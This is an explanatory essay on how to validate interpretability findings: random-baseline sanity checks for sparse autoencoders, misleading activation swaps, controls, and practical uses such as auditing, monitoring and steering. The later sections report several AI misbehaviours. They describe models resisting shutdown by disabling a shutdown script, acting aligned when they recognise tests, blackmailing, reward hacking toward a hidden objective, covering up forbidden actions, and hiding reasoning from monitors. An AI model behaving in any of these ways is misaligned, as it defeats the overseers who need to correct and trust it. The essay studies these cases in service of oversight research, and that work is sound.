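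SAEs may also lack the features a researcher needs. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs for models that process both images and text in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that most features were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and that concepts users wanted were often missing. They removed the least useful features and added a small bottleneck for concepts chosen by the user, which raised their interpretability score by 32.1% and their steerability score by 14.5%.

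The endpoint and monotonic losses are less suited to features found after training, because they change how the rest of the model responds to a concept. Applying them to a finished language model might make its features safer to alter, but it would also change the model the researcher set out to explain.

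## Could meaningless features pass the same tests?

Even a high label score, such as 0.9, means little until someone has run the same test on features with no learned meaning. Random guessing is often too weak a comparison, because researchers usually pick the best feature out of thousands, or train something to find it, and a search that large can produce a good score by luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A simple probe predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, although it read the activations of a BERT model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about sentiment. But it still turns different words into different activations, and the probe can learn the rest from its training examples. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses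 to human emotions in a dead salmon.)

### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real activations but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values.

| Version | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every feature's direction | When each feature is active |
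| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start | When each feature is active, and its direction within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that decide what each feature responds to | The activation threshold and the directions |

The results below are for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active per token. The probe uses only the single best feature for each concept. The causal editing test is RAVEL, in which a trained mask determines which features to swap.

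| Version | Variance explained | Single-feature probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average label score was 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 with full training. About 30% of features scored above 0.7 with the frozen encoder.

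Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline did best on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder did best on label scores and causal editing.

The gaps are also larger than they look, because the baseline for these scores is about 0.5. Guessing gets that score on probing and labels. The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing also gets about 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over this baseline was 87% of the trained SAE's on probing but only a quarter of it on causal editing. Even the probing result is less impressive given that single raw channels were already 65% accurate in *SAEBench*.

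In the other two layers, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, and the frozen versions scored 0.48 to 0.52. These similar scores are little evidence that the frozen versions match the fully trained ones, because none of the SAEs did much better than an edit with no effect. Across all layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with only three training runs per version.

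### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, but its features are not meaningless. Its encoder trains freely, and both the label score and the probe depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder decides. Its directions can also learn a good deal. A vector of length one that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a new component of length 0.6, because

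0.8² + 0.6² = 1

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the random part of the feature is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction. The new part could align exactly with that direction, which would give the feature a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.09.

Causal editing got worse as Korznikov and colleagues made the directions stay closer to their random starting points. The score was 0.73 with a minimum similarity of 0.8, 0.71 with 0.9 and 0.68 with 0.95. It was 0.56 when the directions were completely frozen from the same kind of random start.

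They chose the limit of 0.8 because most directions in an ordinary SAE were still about that close to their starting points after 10% of training, when reconstruction was already nearly at its best. They suspect that SAEs mostly make small adjustments to a random dictionary. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a follow-up study, found that directions moved much more, with a median similarity to the starting direction of 0.23 for a freely trained decoder. On its ablation-based measure, a trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by a factor of only 1.19. The study attributes most of the advantage to the encoder. The measured advantage of a trained SAE therefore depends heavily on how much of the baseline is frozen.

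### Useful directions by chance

The frozen encoder is a better test of what chance alone can produce, since random weights determine what each of its features responds to. Its best single features still reached 64% on probing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes it easier for a random feature to match a concept by chance. If nearly all the variation lay in 20 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a correlation of about 0.78 with a concept in that space. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best correlation with a given concept would be only about 0.09, even with that many features.

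Random features can also pass causal editing tests by chance, because the mask can combine many features. A few hundred random directions can together carry enough of the difference between two cities to pass, even if no single one represents "country".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features in them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%.

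On real activations, frozen versions of TopK again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over. That doesn't follow if the tests are as weak as they argue, because weak tests could also miss a real advantage. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Trained dictionaries for untrained models

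Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fully training their SAEs but giving the language models random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and scored 100 features per SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

The label scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model. In a further control, which replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, label scores fell almost to chance.

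That control suggests what the SAEs had found. A random network still gives each token a recognisable activation, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. In one random model, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have only the token in common. Mathematically, if an activation is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any random matrix W gives

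W x = (W D) z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear steps even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

Heap and colleagues could separate the models by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t in its strongest examples. H is 0 for a feature that is active only on "Stark" and 3 for one that is equally active on eight tokens. H rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models.

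A high H does not by itself show that a feature is meaningful, because the features from the noise control were also spread over many tokens, although their labels were poor. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described by their labels. A high H also can't show that a feature is abstract, since a feature for a list of unrelated words would also score high.

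### Swaps that open a new pathway

Interventions can produce misleading successes of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first unit has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the input to the output. If we copy the activation for x = 5 into a run on x = 1, but only along the diagonal between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and copying along the diagonal adds half of that difference to the second unit.

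Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. They trained a direction so that swapping along it would make the model prefer the other name. Huang and colleagues later used the same kind of learned interchange to locate causal variables. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed.

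| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Swapping the feedforward block's entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer, yet swapping it along one direction removed nearly half of the preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. They regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine because it kept most of its effect after the same removal.

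Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects the genuine third unit in the toy network. When they removed the disconnected part of that unit's direction, the swap moved the output from 1 to only 1.8. They did not scale the remaining vector back to length one, as the original experiments did. Scaling it makes the output 5 again, but it does the same for the misleading diagonal. The test therefore can't tell the two apart in the toy network, with or without this rescaling.

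Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the swap in the feedforward block changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to each answer, so a part can matter even if swapping it alone doesn't change the answer. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues would see a well-supported case as a discovery about causal structure that the network has but doesn't normally use. Either way, the effect is misleading for a researcher who wants to know how the model produces its usual behavior.

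Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a measurement that doesn't depend on settling this. They compare the effect of a learned swap with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, swapping along the diagonal changes the output by 4, swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −4, and swapping the third unit changes it by 4. These sum to 4, the effect of swapping the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has an opposite effect.

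Training often finds such parts. On a sentiment task, learned directions just before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did, depending on the model. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, but when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of the whole swap, most of the excess disappeared. The comparison can still miss some cases, such as the misleading diagonal in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

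### A control for each criterion

| Criterion | Control | What the control would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | Label and score features from a random dictionary | A score that any large dictionary could reach |
| Label score | Shuffle the labels among the features | A score that doesn't depend on the label |
| Predictive value | Pick the best feature from a random dictionary | A lucky pick from many features |
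| Predictive value | Train a predictor on the text alone | Information that a reader could get without the activations |
| Causal effect | Alter a random direction by the same amount | Disruption that any change of that size would cause |
| Causal effect of a learned swap | Swap the whole activation | An effect that comes from the training objective |

The control has to go through the same search as the real feature. If a researcher tries 73,728 features and reports the best one, comparing it with one random feature would make almost any dictionary look good. Hewitt and Liang's random tags serve as this kind of control for probes.

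A random direction can also be too weak a baseline. Real activations hardly vary along most directions in activation space, so later layers may barely respond to changes along them. A stricter comparison uses directions drawn to match the spread of real activations, or other features from the same dictionary.

Many of these controls take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some need only one extra run of the model, and that 20 random draws are enough for a basic significance test. If the real feature beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. A random dictionary takes more compute, because each partly frozen SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three versions alongside any new SAE design, repeating the training where possible, and comparing the results separately for each test.

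## Which test suits which use?

A feature can outperform all of these controls and still be useless for a researcher's purpose. Some researchers therefore judge features by whether they help solve practical problems, while others think it is too early to apply that test.

### Practical problems as a test

Sam Marks of Anthropic worries that findings about a network's internals may be illusory, or true but unimportant. For example, saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, but they looked just as convincing for networks with random weights. A control can expose such an illusion, but researchers often think of the right control only after someone has made a new kind of claim.

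In 2025 Marks proposed another check, in which researchers use a finding to solve a problem that isn't itself about interpretability. The problem could be making the model more honest, but not finding the circuit behind a behavior. Researchers then compare the result with that of the best other method that has the same data and access to the model. A toy problem is enough, because the aim is to show that the finding is real.

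In one of Marks's examples, a classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so an ordinary classifier learns to detect gender. Marks and colleagues identified parts of the model that seemed related to gender and ablated them while training the classifier. The resulting classifier detected profession instead. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies is also a competitive method, so this task is no longer good evidence for the features, though they may still be real.

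Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team, adds that a true finding can still be irrelevant. The team starts from a goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. It then picks a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models to track progress toward that goal.

The team's early work on SAEs had no proxy task. It made SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but nobody knew how a given reconstruction error would affect someone using the features. The team learned more by testing specific predictions. One was that probes on a few SAE features would transfer better than plain probes, which turned out to be mostly false. A proxy task can also test whether researchers understand a model's behavior. If they think they know why a model is being deceptive, they can predict a small change to the prompt that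 will stop the deception.

Proxy tasks can mislead as well. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. The team recommends looking regularly for such gaps, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's post, objects that the post doesn't explain who should look, when, or how.

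In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) would judge research by whether it enables decisions that people would not otherwise have made. The right test then depends on who is deciding. For a developer editing a model, the test is whether the edit works better than prompting and fine-tuning without harming the model's other abilities. For a doctor reading an explanation, the test is whether it improves the doctor's decisions.

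### The case for waiting

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the DeepMind post with a story about Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau argues that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. A commenter on the post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

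Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples don't show how often undirected research succeeds. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers in the field should do such research, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. The team suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for an objective test of any findings.

A stronger argument for patience is that early measurements can make a promising approach look hopeless. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the same year, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in a modern model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, and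 that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. (The estimate counts the two sides of a neuron, its "poles", separately.)

Some of the apparent confusion about what neurons do came from the tools used to interpret them. One tool considered only the preceding text, so it reported unrelated functions for a neuron about the *Titanic*. In many of those cases, the neuron was responding to text that was followed by the word "boat".

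The old and new figures come from different models and use different standards, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to better tools. Cammarata also presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A cleaner comparison comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The original score may have been accurate for that network, but it was a poor guide to neural networks in general. If Cammarata is right, researchers can often study neurons directly, without an SAE.

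Practical tests also influence which research continues. Yogesh points out in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability tools take extra work, yet researchers compare them with methods that don't. This favors research that passes the test, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks produce their behavior, built from interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted toward practical research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

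One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading its output reveals less. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But the team is continuing some basic research, so it acted out of urgency as well as disappointment.

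### What a failed application shows

These positions are closer than they sound, because Google DeepMind wants some basic research to continue and Orgad and colleagues don't ask every project to be useful immediately. They disagree more sharply about what to conclude when an application fails.

The DeepMind team treated the poor transfer of SAE probes as evidence against SAEs, while Marks, who also favors practical tests, blamed the test. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. On that view, a failure to detect a known concept mainly suggests that the task was a poor choice. Google DeepMind now takes a similar position. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for.

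How much a failure should count depends on how often sound features would succeed. Let s be the chance of success if the features are sound and u the chance if they are not. Then

odds that the features are sound, after a failure = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − u)

If sound features pass a test 90% of the time and unsound ones pass 10% of the time, a failure divides the odds that a feature is sound by nine. But if sound features pass only 20% of the time and unsound ones still pass 10%, a failure lowers those odds by just 11%, while a pass doubles them.

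A poor score on the spurious correlation test from *SAEBench* is weak evidence against a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The test resembles Marks's task with professors and nurses, and Chanin found that even a perfect SAE scored below some trained ones on it.

If researchers blame the task after every failure, no result can count against the features. Anyone who thinks a test is unfair should be able to name one that valid features would pass, preferably before running it.

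### Does a working predictor need a label?

The other real disagreement is about labels. Google DeepMind prefers evidence that a vector built from prompts about being evaluated changes how often a model resorts to blackmail. It finds this more useful than a causal feature whose top passages suggest evaluation awareness, since someone has to interpret those passages to decide what the feature means, and the vector's effect can be observed in the model's behavior.

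Marks imagines a choice between two AI doctors, one that diagnoses correctly 99% of the time and another that is right only 95% of the time but can be fully understood. Marks expects most patients to pick the first, which is sensible only if the 99% also holds for the patient who is choosing. In another of Marks's examples, all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others come from another. A classifier trained on them could learn to tell the hospitals apart and score almost perfectly on similar data.

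A readable label is most useful when someone has to judge what a predictor relies on but can't get the data to test it. For example, a feature labelled as a mark of the first hospital could reveal that the predictor relies on that mark before anyone had collected X-rays from elsewhere. The label is only a warning, because it could be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature with a label about mathematical notation tracked text length.

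### Finding unexpected behavior

Labelled features can suggest behaviors that nobody has thought of, and that nobody could therefore have trained a probe to detect. People then check these suggestions by other means, so a wrong label may only waste their time. But if a feature fails to activate, they can miss the behavior completely, so sensitivity matters as well as the label score. The most direct test is to have people audit a model with a hidden problem and compare those who have the features with those who don't.

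Anthropic ran an audit of this kind on the model that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. One team trained the model, and four others, who didn't know what was wrong with it, received it with a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, they were told about one of its 52 odd habits and had to explain the cause. Three of the four teams identified the hidden objective, using SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and analysis of the training data. Because Anthropic had planted the objective, it could confirm the answer.

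Some methods that used only the model's behavior also worked well in the audit, so it doesn't show that features were the best tool. Google DeepMind adds that the sample contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search by meaning. The same approach might not expose a goal that arose without such documents.

Features have also helped researchers discover things that nobody had planted. Researchers using SAEs to study why models make things up found features that seemed to be active only on names the model knew facts about, or only on names it didn't. Steering with these features made the model invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Many steering vectors could disrupt such answers, but Google DeepMind finds this case more convincing because the search for the features had nothing to do with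 refusing to answer.

The most likely mistake in an audit is believing a suggestive label. With 100 active features per token, a 1,000-token transcript contains 100,000 activations. If one in 10,000 looked incriminating by accident, an investigator would have ten false leads. A lead becomes credible once it correctly predicts something new, such as which change to the prompt will stop the behavior. The same caution applies to free-text descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 privately believed it was being tested, then looked for support from independent methods.

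### Monitoring

A monitor checks a model's conversations and raises an alarm when it detects a particular behavior, so its features must predict that behavior, especially on inputs unlike the monitor's training data. The features don't need readable labels or a causal effect on the behavior. But a high AUC isn't enough, because the behavior is usually rare and most alarms can still be false.

A test of a monitor should count false alarms at the threshold people will use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a monitor catches 95% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

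A monitor that reads activations is worth using only if it catches something that a monitor reading the text would miss. Its test should include such cases, for instance problems the model solves without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Readable output could still help the person who has to decide which alarms to take seriously.

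Plain probes are a sensible starting point for a monitor because they did well against SAE features, but Google DeepMind cites a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, except when the data were only in English. Any predictor may have learned a sign of misbehavior that a later model no longer shows, such as the admission that the lie detector needs. The developer would then see fewer alarms and might conclude that the model had improved.

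### Steering

Steering requires a feature whose causal effect holds across contexts, with few side effects. Labels can help researchers find candidate features, but only by intervening on them can researchers learn which ones work. They should also compare the results with those from prompting and simple steering vectors.

Google DeepMind recounts that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against the developer's intent, because the model recognised the tests and acted accordingly. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAE features did not beat it, although the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

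The case also shows how steering can succeed for the wrong reason. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it more likely to blackmail anyone. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would not have solved this problem, because that vector might also push the model toward misbehavior. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened with Sonnet, but considers it important to check. One check would be to apply the vector in situations that the model already treats as real. If misbehavior rises there too, the vector is doing more than stopping the model from treating the situation as a test.

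### Explaining a decision to a person

An explanation has to name something that affected the decision, in words its audience understands. Orgad and colleagues point out that these are separate requirements, since an accurate explanation can be unusable. A readable explanation can also be false, so a good test combines interventions on the model with a study of the people who will read the explanation.

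Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe an explanation that passed the first half of this test. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the prompt also stated that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The researchers traced this drop to features for detecting harm and for refusing, which together made the model pay less attention to the correct option. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

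That result is strong evidence that the refusal feature mattered. By itself, it doesn't confirm the claim about attention, because suppressing refusal might have restored the answers in some other way. A more specific prediction would be that restoring attention to the correct option, without changing the refusal feature, also restores the answer.

Sometimes a model's behavior can be explained without features. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so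 the explanation may not apply to them.

In the second half of the test, Orgad and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps people do their own task better. Earlier studies suggest that it does not reliably help. Researchers could give one group the real explanation and another group a plausible but false one, then ask both to decide when to trust the model on new cases. If both groups are equally confident and equally accurate, the real explanation has reassured people without helping them judge when to trust the model.
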